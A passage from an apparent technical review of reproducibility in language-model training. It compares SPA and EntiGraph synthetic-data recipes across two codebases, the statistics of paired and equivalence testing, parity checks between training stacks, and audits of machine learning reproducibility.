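Each codebase came with its own recipe. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, assuming that every sequence is full and both schedules end at zero.

| Setting | SPA's codebase | EntiGraph's codebase |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Warmup | 3% of steps | 5% of steps |
| Decay after the peak | linear | cosine |
| Batch size | 64 sequences | 16 sequences |
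| Sequence length | 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 2 |
| Replay of general text | none | 10% |
| Optimizer steps | about 6,900 | about 27,800 |
| Sum of the learning rates | 0.104 | 0.069 |

SPA's peak learning rate is six times EntiGraph's, but the recipes are more alike than this makes them look, because EntiGraph's smaller batches give it four times as many steps. The sum of the learning rates, used earlier as a rough limit on how far a weight can move, is about 1.5 times as large for SPA's recipe as for EntiGraph's.

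Replay means mixing general text into the training data so that the model forgets less of what it already knew. With a probability of 10%, EntiGraph's code loads text from RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, instead of synthetic text. Yang and colleagues' 41-hour estimate of the training time covers only two passes over 455 million tokens, so the replay seems to replace synthetic text rather than lengthen the run. A model trained in EntiGraph's codebase therefore gets about 10% less synthetic text than one trained in SPA's.

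*Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a third recipe to compare EntiGraph with its own dataset, SoG, on the same reading questions. The peak learning rate was also 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the batch size was 64. On 455 million tokens, the learning rate summed over all training steps would be only 0.017, a quarter of the sum in EntiGraph's recipe. SoG did slightly worse than EntiGraph on this test, but the recipe may have undertrained both. Tang and colleagues copied SoG's best published score into their comparison and note that it came from a different Llama model. Their comparison therefore mixes the effects of the data, the recipe and the starting model.

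### The four scores

The cross between SPA and EntiGraph avoids most of this problem because every run starts from the same model and each dataset is used in both codebases. The table gives accuracy in percent and differences in percentage points.

| | SPA's codebase | EntiGraph's codebase | Codebase effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA data | 57.03 | 56.64 | 0.39 |
| EntiGraph data | 55.64 | 54.50 | 1.14 |
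| Data effect | 1.39 | 2.14 | |

SPA's data scored higher in both codebases, and both datasets scored higher in SPA's codebase. The advantage of SPA's data was 2.14 − 1.39 = 0.75 points larger in EntiGraph's codebase than in SPA's own. We would expect the opposite if Tang and colleagues had tuned their recipe to favor their own data.

But this pattern depends on using the rerun score for EntiGraph's data in EntiGraph's codebase. Tang and colleagues measured 54.50 in their rerun, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 56.22. With the published score, SPA's data leads by 0.42 points in EntiGraph's codebase instead of 2.14. EntiGraph's data then scores 0.58 points higher in its own codebase than in SPA's, and the interaction changes sign, to −0.97. Each dataset now does best in the codebase it came with, as would be expected if each recipe suited its own data.

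These opposite readings come from two runs of what should be the same training. Averaging the two scores gives 55.36 for the cell and an interaction of only −0.11.

The headline comparison in Tang and colleagues' paper is between SPA's 57.03 and the published 56.22, a margin of 0.81 points, but the two scores differ in both data and codebase. Within SPA's codebase the margin is 1.39, so using the published score made SPA's lead look smaller. Even so, the shortfall in the rerun is more than twice the 0.81-point margin.

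### Where the 1.72 points might have gone

Scoring is one possible cause. Before any training, Llama 3 8B scored 39.49% in Yang and colleagues' evaluation and 39.27% in Tang and colleagues', a difference of only about 10 answers. But the two evaluations could still give different scores to a trained model that formats its answers differently from the base model.

The evaluation seems to have done more than count correct answers out of 4,609, because no such count would give a score of 55.64%, 57.03% or 56.64%. For example, 2,564 correct answers would give 55.63%, and 2,565 would give 55.65%.

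A likely explanation comes from *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026), which reports that EntiGraph's public scoring code inflates accuracy by leaving replies without a readable answer out of the denominator. If a model gets 2,500 questions right and gives no readable answer to 109, its score is 54.2% when those 109 count as wrong and 55.6% when the code drops them. A small change in how often a model breaks the format could therefore produce a difference as large as most of those in the table.

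When Yamamoto and Kawahara trained their own reproduction from the base model and kept every question in the denominator, its accuracy fell to about 47%. The scoring may not explain the whole drop, because they also had to replay different text now that part of RedPajama is no longer available. Tang and colleagues may have had the same problem when they reran EntiGraph's recipe, but they do not say which text they used.

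Yamamoto and Kawahara then switched to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and a different prompt, and got 56.21%. This nearly matches the published EntiGraph score but doesn't confirm it, because the starting model, the prompt and the scoring rule had all changed.

Scoring Yang and colleagues' released model weights with Tang and colleagues' evaluation code could narrow down the cause without any new training. A result near 56.2% would mean that the gap arose in training, and one near 54.5% would suggest that it arose in scoring. Tang and colleagues do not report such a test.

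### How much of the table could be chance?

With accuracy near 56% on 4,609 questions, each score has a standard error of 0.73 points from the choice of questions. If two models had answered separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.03 points.

All four models answered the same questions, so much of this error cancels. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, does not affect the difference. If $q$ is the share of questions that only one of the two gets right, $d$ is the difference in accuracy and $N$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

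$$\mathrm{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose the two models in SPA's codebase disagree in this way on 20% of the questions, or 922. A lead of 1.39 points then means SPA's model alone is right on about 493 of them and EntiGraph's alone on about 429. The standard error is 0.66 points, so the lead is about 2.1 standard errors. If each model had answered an independent set of questions, the lead would be only 1.3 standard errors. Tang and colleagues' table contains only total scores, so readers cannot calculate $q$ from it.

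The questions also come in groups of about 17 per article. A model that learned one article badly will probably miss several of its questions, so the 4,609 questions carry less information than 4,609 unrelated ones would. A more careful analysis would calculate the difference in accuracy between the models for each article and base the standard error on those 265 differences.

Paired scoring doesn't reduce variation between training runs, and each cell in the table comes from a single run. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that reruns on this benchmark differ by about 1 point, and that the best scores from three seeds of their method had a standard deviation of 1.75 points. They measured both in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, so continued pretraining may vary less or more. The two EntiGraph runs in EntiGraph's codebase scored 1.72 points apart, which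 gives another rough estimate of the standard deviation, 1.2 points.

If each cell has a standard deviation of $s$, the standard errors of the average effects and of the interaction are

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{average effect}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{4s^2} = s, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\text{interaction}) = \sqrt{4s^2} = 2s.$$

The next table applies this with a standard deviation of 1 point. The last column gives the number of runs per cell needed to detect an effect of the estimated size with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

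| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error with one run per cell | Runs needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average data effect | 1.77 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Average codebase effect | 0.77 | 1.0 | 14 |
| Interaction | 0.75 | 2.0 | 56 |

Of the three effects, only the data effect stands out from the noise, and only weakly. If the datasets were equally good, SPA's dataset would still score higher in both codebases about a quarter of the time. The interaction is far too small to interpret.

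Three runs per cell would make 12 runs in total. At 41 hours each on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, they would take about three weeks, which is feasible for many research groups. Measuring the interaction would take 224 runs and more than a year on the same machine.

### What else differed between the cells

The data effect reflects both the rewriting method and the model that wrote the text. GPT-4 Turbo wrote EntiGraph's text and gpt-oss-120b wrote SPA's, and in Tang and colleagues' smaller experiments the choice of model greatly affected accuracy. With 27 million tokens of plain questions and answers, accuracy was 52.99% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and 47.47% when gpt-oss-120b did. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o raised SPA's score at that size from 52.26% to 55.49%.

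These differences of 3 to 5.5 points are larger than the data effect. They suggest that the weaker writer model lowered SPA's accuracy and that SPA's prompts may be better than the cross implies. A direct test would require writing both datasets with the same model at full size.

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate the synthetic text for both methods on MultiHop-RAG, the test based on news articles. SPA scored higher than EntiGraph by 1.22 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 4.05 with Llama 3 8B. This is better evidence about the methods themselves, but it comes from 15 million tokens of synthetic text and one codebase.

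The codebase effect also mixes the effects of learning rate, batch size, schedule and replay with that of the code itself, so a gap between the columns would not show that either program had a bug. Replay alone could account for part of the gap. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate from EntiGraph's published scaling curve that about 409 million more tokens would raise accuracy by 3 points. At that rate, 10% less synthetic text would lower accuracy by about half a point. The actual drop is probably smaller, because with two passes the model still trains on nearly all of the text at least once.

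Replay also helps a model keep its general knowledge, which the reading questions do not measure. Without replay, training on SPA's data lowered Llama 3 8B's average on four general tests from 58.56% to 54.33%, and training on EntiGraph's data lowered it to 54.24%. Tang and colleagues left out replay to compare the datasets directly, and they did not report these tests for the models trained in EntiGraph's codebase. Those models may have lost a little accuracy on the reading questions but kept more of their general knowledge, in which case SPA's codebase would be better only on the reading questions.

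The codebase effect might also be larger with less data. In their SQuAD experiments, Tang and colleagues found training "highly sensitive to hyperparameters" when the synthetic corpus was small, so they tuned them separately at those sizes. They crossed the two datasets with the two codebases only at 455 million tokens.

### Four frameworks with matched settings

To measure the effect of the software alone, researchers have to keep the recipe fixed. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for programming, did this when it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on about 75,000 programming examples in four frameworks, with the same learning rate, batch size, warmup, number of epochs and order of examples. The frameworks were LLaMA-Factory, verl, MS-Swift (which runs on Megatron) and a script built on the Transformers Trainer.

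The tests were HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and versions of both with stricter checks, marked with a plus sign. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the MBPP scores fit a version with 378. On that basis, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved problems:

| Framework | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers Trainer | 139 | 127 | 324 | 273 | 20 minutes |
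| LLaMA-Factory | 143 | 126 | 325 | 278 | 50 minutes |
| MS-Swift | 143 | 127 | 324 | 278 | 20 minutes |
| verl | 141 | 125 | 325 | 275 | 2 hours |

On HumanEval, the best and worst frameworks are four problems apart, or 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the 2.7-point standard error of a single score. The order also changes between tests, with the Transformers Trainer last on HumanEval but tied for first on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems. These scores are not evidence that one framework trains better models than another, but training took six times as long in verl as in the two fastest frameworks.

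The agreement is weaker evidence that the frameworks are equivalent. LLaMA-Factory still computed the mean of means when Limozin and colleagues examined it in 2026, yet it ties for the best score on three of the four tests. An error that lowers the score by less than a point changes the outcome of about one HumanEval problem, so these tests could not have detected it.

The training was also very light. Three epochs at a batch size of 256 take about 880 steps, and with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the learning rates summed over all steps come to less than 0.001. That is under a hundredth of the sum in SPA's recipe, so the frameworks had less opportunity to produce different results. The comparison does not include a score for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the training changed the score.

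Changing the recipe had a much larger effect than changing the framework. In a separate experiment on the same examples, the survey varied the batch size for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its MBPP accuracy was 86.0% at a batch size of 64, 55.6% at 512 and 16.9% at 2,048. Three epochs take about 3,500 updates at a batch size of 64 but only about 110 at 2,048, so the model probably had too few updates to learn the task at the larger size. The 14-billion-weight model was much less sensitive, with HumanEval accuracy of 87.2% at a batch size of 256 and 86.0% at 1,024. The effect of a fourfold difference in batch size, like the one between SPA's and EntiGraph's recipes, can therefore vary greatly between models.

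## What agreement and disagreement between codebases establish

Readers usually draw three conclusions from comparing final scores across two codebases, and each can be wrong because it relies on premises that the comparison does not test. The first is that a result is confirmed if both codebases give it. The second is that a difference between them points to a bug. The third is that a dataset is better if it wins in both, as SPA did against EntiGraph.

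### "Both codebases agree, so the result is sound"

This argument assumes that a fault that distorts the score in one codebase would probably be absent from the other. Suppose each codebase has a 10% chance of containing a fault that lowers the score. If the faults are independent, the chance that both codebases contain one is 1%. If half of the risk comes from a library that both use, the chance is about 5%, and adding a third codebase built on the same library would hardly reduce it.

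Software engineers tested this assumption in the 1980s. Some had proposed N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested 28th version.

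Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two programs fail on the same input is

$$P_{\geq 2} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would give about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together.

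About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Copying is an unlikely explanation because the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone.

Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, describes a recent replication that found the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 69 versions of the same program in three languages. The Pascal versions failed together on 426 inputs, where 6 would be expected if they failed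 independently. For Python the figures were 424 and 57, and for Rust 424 and 6. A second training codebase written by a coding agent may therefore contain some of the same mistakes as the first.

These were small programs for a single problem, but the same thing has happened in training software. OpenRLHF and verl have separately written training loops, yet for a time both computed the mean of means, because it is natural to average the loss within each micro-batch. During that time, the two codebases could have agreed while both were wrong.

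Two codebases are more likely to agree on a wrong score if they share libraries. For example, a team that trained in TRL and checked the result in LLaMA-Factory could have hit the DeepSpeed offloading bug in both and gotten matching scores that were about 5 points too low. A shared error can also come from outside the training software. EntiGraph's public scoring code, for instance, can inflate both scores if it is used for both runs.

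If a team corrects its code only until it reproduces the published number, the match partly reflects when the team stopped looking for faults. The scores may also match because faults that raise the score cancel out faults that lower it.

Agreement is still useful evidence. By Knight and Leveson's figures, about 16,500 inputs made at least one program fail, and on 92% of these only one program failed. Comparing the programs' outputs would have exposed all of these single failures, although one unreliable program caused more than half of them. A second codebase can catch many faults, but it is more likely to share a fault with the first than it would be if their faults were independent.

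We therefore learn little from the number of codebases compared unless we know how they differ. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, compared PyTorch with numbat, a training library they wrote from scratch in the language Zig. They distinguish independence in the numerical code, in the training loop, and in the programming language that runs the loop. They ran numbat from six languages, which they describe as one test of the arithmetic and six tests of everything else. Using the extra languages exposed four faults in areas such as memory management. One arose because the Go language can move a task between processor threads, while numbat kept some of its settings separately for each thread.

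### When are two scores equal?

If a statistical test finds no significant difference between two codebases, that means only that chance could easily have produced the observed difference. With few runs or noisy scores, chance could produce even a large difference. Researchers often treat a nonsignificant result as evidence that the codebases agree, which makes a careless experiment more likely than a careful one to lead to that conclusion.

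An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before training, the team chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that it would regard as unimportant. It then has to show that the true difference is smaller than that. If $d$ is the observed difference between the two averages, the codebases pass when

$$d - t\,\mathrm{SE}(d) > -\delta \quad\text{and}\quad d + t\,\mathrm{SE}(d) < \delta.$$

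The multiplier $t$ is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level. It is 1.64 with many runs and 2.13 with three runs per codebase. Together, the two conditions require the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

The table shows the results of both kinds of test for three invented comparisons. In each, one codebase scores 0.4 points higher on average than the other, and the margin is 1 point.

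| Runs per codebase | Standard deviation | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | −1.3 to 2.1 | no | not shown |
| 30 | 1.0 | −0.03 to 0.8 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | yes | yes |

The top row shows the usual situation, in which the codebases might be equal or one might be 2 points better. In the bottom row, the difference is real but too small to matter for this purpose. The match between the repaired OpenRLHF and verl is similarly precise, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.5 points.

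If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per codebase needed to pass the test 80% of the time is about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.64+1.28)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, it takes about 17 runs to show that two codebases agree to within 1 point, and about 69 to show that they agree to within half a point. Showing close agreement therefore takes as many runs as detecting a small difference.

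The team has to choose the margin in advance because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. The right margin depends on what the comparison is for. Tang and colleagues' headline lead over EntiGraph is 0.81 points, so if the team showed only that the codebases agree within 2 points, it still wouldn't know whether changing codebases could erase that lead.

### "They disagree, so one has a bug"

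This conclusion follows only if the two teams used the same data, settings and scoring, and if the gap is larger than the spread between identical runs. These conditions can be hard to establish, as an unexplained gap in research on code-writing models shows.

van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, a master's thesis, fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with 770 million weights, on a set of programming-competition problems called APPS. The model's pass@1, the percentage of problems it solves on average with one attempt, was 0.22. The paper that introduced CodeRL, a reinforcement-learning method, had reported 2.00 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. This is a ninefold gap, and the thesis gives a standard deviation of only 0.08.

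The two teams had done many things differently. The CodeRL team trained on the full training set and all its reference solutions. van der Vleuten held some problems back for validation, used only the first solution to each problem and removed example tests from the prompts. The learning-rate schedules probably differed as well. For scoring, the CodeRL team used a temperature of 0.6, excluded the least probable tokens and drew 1,000 samples per problem, while van der Vleuten used a temperature of 0.8 and drew 10. van der Vleuten listed most of these differences as possible causes but lacked the computing power to test them.

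Some can be partly ruled out from the published numbers. The thesis suggests that drawing more samples would help raise the score, but it estimates pass@k from $n$ samples, of which $c$ are correct, as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is just $c/n$, whose expected value doesn't depend on $n$. More samples make the estimate steadier but not higher.

Temperature probably explains part of the gap. One of van der Vleuten's other models scored 0.19 at a temperature of 0.8 and 0.41 when it always chose the most probable token. But even when the ordinary fine-tuned model always chose the most probable token and had a second attempt at failed problems, it scored only 0.66. That leaves a threefold gap, which may come from the training or from another part of the scoring.

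The gap also appears outside the thesis. Another team, whose sampling settings van der Vleuten had copied, reported a pass@1 of 0.70 for GPT-J, while the CodeRL paper gives 1.82. This makes a bug specific to van der Vleuten's code a less likely explanation, but nobody has found the cause.

### Rerunning the reference

Even when the settings are nearly identical, a gap between two results is hard to interpret without knowing how much the reference result varies. In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, Tran and Dang (2026) used numbat to train the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from random weights. They compared numbat with the PyTorch version of llm.c, a well-documented public program for training the same model, running both on the same three GPUs.

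The model trained in numbat had lower loss on held-out text than the other model at all eight measurements during the first 2,000 steps, by 0.0608 on average. This is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because a run that gets ahead by luck may stay ahead for a long time.

Tran and Dang therefore ran the reference again on another machine with two GPUs. At step 2,000, the two reference runs were 0.0035 apart, while numbat and the original reference were 0.0412 apart. The paper compares the 0.0035 gap at that one step with the average gap of 0.0608 between frameworks over eight steps, which is not a like-for-like comparison. In the published curves, the reference runs were 0.0068 apart on average over the same eight steps. The gap between frameworks is still about nine times larger, so it is probably real.

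The rerun took a few hours, and it affects what we can conclude about the difference between numbat and llm.c. If the two reference runs had been 0.05 apart, that variation alone would have explained the difference. Rerunning with new random starting weights would be an even better control, because changing the machine may move the curve less than changing the seed.

Tran and Dang's preferred explanation, that numbat processed more text per step, does not fit their numbers. Numbat's batch was 0.195% larger than llm.c's standard batch, which cannot be split evenly over three GPUs. By step 2,000 the extra text amounts to about four steps. The loss was then falling by about 0.0002 per step, so the extra text explains roughly 0.001 of the gap. The original reference also ran on three GPUs, so it presumably had the larger batch too, in which case the extra text explains none of the gap.

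Before the full run, Tran and Dang loaded llm.c's weights into numbat and tested it on a fixed batch. The loss, all 148 sets of gradients and the results of ten optimizer steps matched within llm.c's tolerance. This makes a simple arithmetic fault unlikely, but the test didn't cover how each program sets its random starting weights. Training both programs from the same saved weights would test whether that step contributes to a difference in their results.

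For now, either program could have a bug, or both could be correct and differ in some undocumented detail. The lower loss doesn't show which one is right. The gap had narrowed to 0.028 by step 6,250, measured against the second reference run. Numbat finished the full training at a loss of 3.2588, close to llm.c's published 3.29.

### A ladder of parity checks

A final score depends on every stage of training and scoring, so it is hard to tell from a gap in scores where the codebases differ. It is easier to compare them stage by stage, starting with checks that take minutes. If one check fails, the team can fix the cause before running the next.

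| Check | Agreement to expect | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs and loss masks | exact, on every GPU | wrong chat template, masked end-of-sequence token, truncated answers |
| Loss before the first update | equal apart from rounding | wrongly loaded weights, different averaging of the loss |
| Gradient norm before clipping | equal apart from rounding at the first step | dropped micro-batches, wrongly scaled gradients |
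| Loss curve | within the spread of reruns | faults in the optimizer or schedule |
| Final score over several seeds | within a margin set in advance | faults that the cheaper checks missed |

The token check comes first because token errors can have large effects. In their earlier study, Tran and Dang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on 168,574 medical exam questions in both PyTorch and numbat. At one point numbat used a generic chat template instead of the model's own, which raised the held-out loss by 0.15 although the training metrics looked normal. Two arithmetic faults changed the loss by only 0.0003. Comparing the loss before training had not revealed the template fault, but comparing the tokens of individual examples did.

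The check should cover every GPU because a distributed run can read the wrong examples without raising an error. In an early version of numbat's multi-GPU code, all the GPUs read the same text from the beginning, so the extra GPUs repeated the first one's work. Their losses were identical, which looked like perfect synchronization.

Comparing the loss before the first update tests the model's forward pass without involving the optimizer. In the medical study, this loss was 3.672389 in both codebases. The comparison is only meaningful if both codebases score the same examples. The examples should also vary in length and fill several micro-batches. If they are all the same length, averaging the micro-batch means gives the same loss as averaging over all tokens, so the comparison would not show that the codebases average differently.

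Gradient norms can match simply because the software recorded them after clipping. In Tran and Dang's medical study, the median norms before clipping were 3.238 and 3.240, and every step exceeded the clipping limit of 1.0. Norms recorded after clipping would have been 1.0 in both stacks, even if the gradients had been quite different. The number of machines can also change the reported norm, so Limozin and colleagues compared OpenRLHF and verl on a single machine. Equal norms don't prove that the gradients are equal, since two gradients can have the same length and point in different directions. Comparing the gradients layer by layer is a stricter test.

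Loss curves can reveal faults that build up over many steps, and the way two curves differ can hint at the cause. In Limozin and colleagues' experiment, the DeepSpeed bug shifted the average loss, while the mean of means made the curve more erratic without shifting the average. OpenRLHF's curve matched verl's only after both problems were fixed.

In the medical study, the two stacks' held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average over 42 measurements, and the sign of the difference changed 12 times. That looks like random variation, but Tran and Dang used a single seed and did not measure how much either stack varies by itself, so they acknowledge that calling the difference small is a judgment. Their comparison exposed 17 faults. The record of which check found which fault comes from development notes, and a different order of checks might have given other results. Nobody else can repeat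 the comparison yet because numbat is not public.

Scoring code needs its own parity check. Before training GPT-2, Tran and Dang scored OpenAI's released model with their own program and with llm.c's, and both programs gave 29.55% on the same 10,042 questions. In the medical study, an evaluation fault looked like a training failure because the program evaluated the model without its LoRA adapter, so the held-out loss never improved.

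### "Dataset A wins in both codebases, so A is better"

Even if neither codebase has bugs and the differences are larger than the noise, this conclusion holds only for the recipes the teams tried. Suppose dataset A scores 56 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 57 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 56 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, while dataset B scores 54, 56 and 59. A team that tries verl's default rate (10⁻⁵) and TRL's (2 × 10⁻⁵) will find A ahead by 2 points and 1 point. But when each dataset is trained at its best rate, B is ahead by 2 points. The cross between SPA and EntiGraph has this limitation because it covers only two recipes, and neither team tuned its recipe for the other's data.

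The dataset that gives the highest accuracy under a fixed training recipe may not be the best after tuning, so both comparisons are useful. The fixed-recipe comparison is relevant to people who will use a library's defaults or cannot run a hyperparameter search. It also prevents a common bias, in which researchers spend weeks tuning their own method and run the competitor once. However, the recipe was often chosen while working with one of the datasets, so it may suit that dataset best.

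Tuning suits a team that plans one expensive training run and will search for good settings first. It also guards against the false winners that a single learning rate produced among LoRA variants. But the comparison is fair only if each dataset gets the same number of trials and the team picks the settings on questions it doesn't use for the final score. Trying three learning rates with three seeds on two datasets takes 18 runs. At EntiGraph's 41 hours per run, that is about a month on one machine. For most purposes, publishing the scores at all three rates would be better than choosing either approach, because readers could then see whether the ranking depends on the rate.

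The best-known argument for fixed settings is that a useful change should work without special tuning. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) made this argument about model design in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They reimplemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement.

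To test whether tuning would have helped, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the initial result, and the better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the unmodified model's 2.182. They did depart from the fixed recipe for two other designs, which did much better with a different optimizer.

Many of the changes that did help were small, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues suggest that improvements may depend on details of the implementation. This is plausible but hard to separate from other explanations. The successful designs from their own codebase included two forms of mixture of experts, which adds many weights but uses only some of them for each token. Mixture of experts has since spread to many other codebases, so its success did not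 depend on the original codebase. Implementation errors are unlikely to explain the failures, since the inventors of six techniques checked the new code and found it correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 newer changes in models of 1.2 billion weights, all trained under one recipe. Six changes scored significantly higher than the unmodified model at the usual 5% level. But with 19 tests at that level, there is a 62% chance of at least one false positive if no change has any effect. Only two improvements remained significant after a correction for this. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of the three seeds.

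The two questions can have different answers, as they do for HybridNorm. It fails at the larger size under the shared recipe, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might make it stable. The codebase can also limit what a comparison tests. They left out part of another design, HyperConnections, because the shared code did not support it, so its poor score may not reflect the full design.

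Both studies concern model designs, and datasets may behave differently. The newer one also shows how easily "no significant gain" can be mistaken for "no gain". Zhao and colleagues ran the unmodified model with three seeds and measured a standard deviation of 0.21 points, but trained most of the changed models only once. The model with GeGLU scored 0.05 points above the unmodified model. If its scores vary as much as the unmodified model's, the 90% interval for GeGLU's effect runs from about −0.65 to 0.75 points. The largest gain from any change at 1.2 billion weights was 0.9 points, so this result doesn't rule out GeGLU helping nearly as much as the best change at that size.

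## The wider reproducibility crisis in machine learning evaluation

The faults described so far were found because someone had a reason to look, so they can't show how common such faults are. Several researchers have tried to find out by choosing a set of papers and trying to reproduce their results. Their success rates range from about 8% to 86%, largely because they had different materials to work with and counted success differently.

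### Counting the papers that reproduce

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, describes trying to implement 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeding for 162 (63.5%). In ACM's terms, these attempts were closer to replications than reproductions, because Raff wrote the code.

A paper passed if Raff could confirm at least 75% of its claims. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, or better. The EntiGraph rerun would pass under that rule, since it scored only 3% below the published result. An SFT baseline weakened by the DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF bugs would pass too, because a second team using software without the bugs would score higher, which the rule accepts. Raff's survey can therefore show whether methods work at all, but it would miss most of the gaps between codebases.

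Results are much easier to reproduce when researchers can use the original code. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight because they couldn't access the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They reproduced six fully and five partly. Counting partial successes, they reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data and 33% of those that shared only data.

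Those percentages are six papers out of seven and five out of 15. The 95% confidence intervals are 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. If sharing code made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about 6% of the time. Because of the time limit, a sound paper that needs 60 hours of work counts as a failure.

Other studies judge papers by what they document, without running any code. Gundersen and Kjensmo used this approach in 2018 to estimate that 26% of papers at two AI conferences were reproducible. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five conferences. They found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, and estimated that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64% over the same period.

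That estimate applies the two success rates from Gundersen and colleagues to every year. In 2024, 64% of papers had code and data and another 27% had only data, so the calculation is

$$0.64 \times 86\% + 0.27 \times 33\% \approx 64\%.$$

The estimated rise therefore reflects only an increase in sharing, which is multiplied by a fixed success rate from seven papers published in 2016 or earlier. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly uncertain. They also counted a paper as sharing code if it mentioned a link, whether or not the link worked.

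### Two audits of one conference

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago professor, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a machine learning conference. AI agents ran the released code and compared the results with the papers. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only eight. 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims.

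程 warns that a failed reproduction is very different from fraud. Many papers could not be reproduced because files were missing or old library versions no longer worked together, and four relied on models that had since gone offline. Some discrepancies were more serious. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%.

In the same month, Hugging Face held an open challenge to reproduce ICML papers. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that participants fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and falsified or contested at least one in 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claimed falsifications turned out to be wrong.

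The percentages in both audits are low partly because the teams lacked money. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML talk papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered each of the first 750 participants $20 of GPU credit. Many results were inconclusive because the team could afford only a small version of the experiment, so a claim left unconfirmed in these audits may still be true.

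### Leakage in other sciences

Leakage means that information from the test reaches the model during training, for example when scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. The model then scores better on the test than it would on new patients. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of this problem from many scientific fields in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). Seventeen of these reviews found leakage or related faults in a total of 275 papers. The reviews found faults in all 62 of the radiology papers they examined, all 17 on satellite imaging and 11 of 58 in software engineering.

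These figures cover sciences that use machine learning as a tool, and reviewers probably looked first in fields where they suspected problems. The figures therefore don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole.

### An early warning from reinforcement learning

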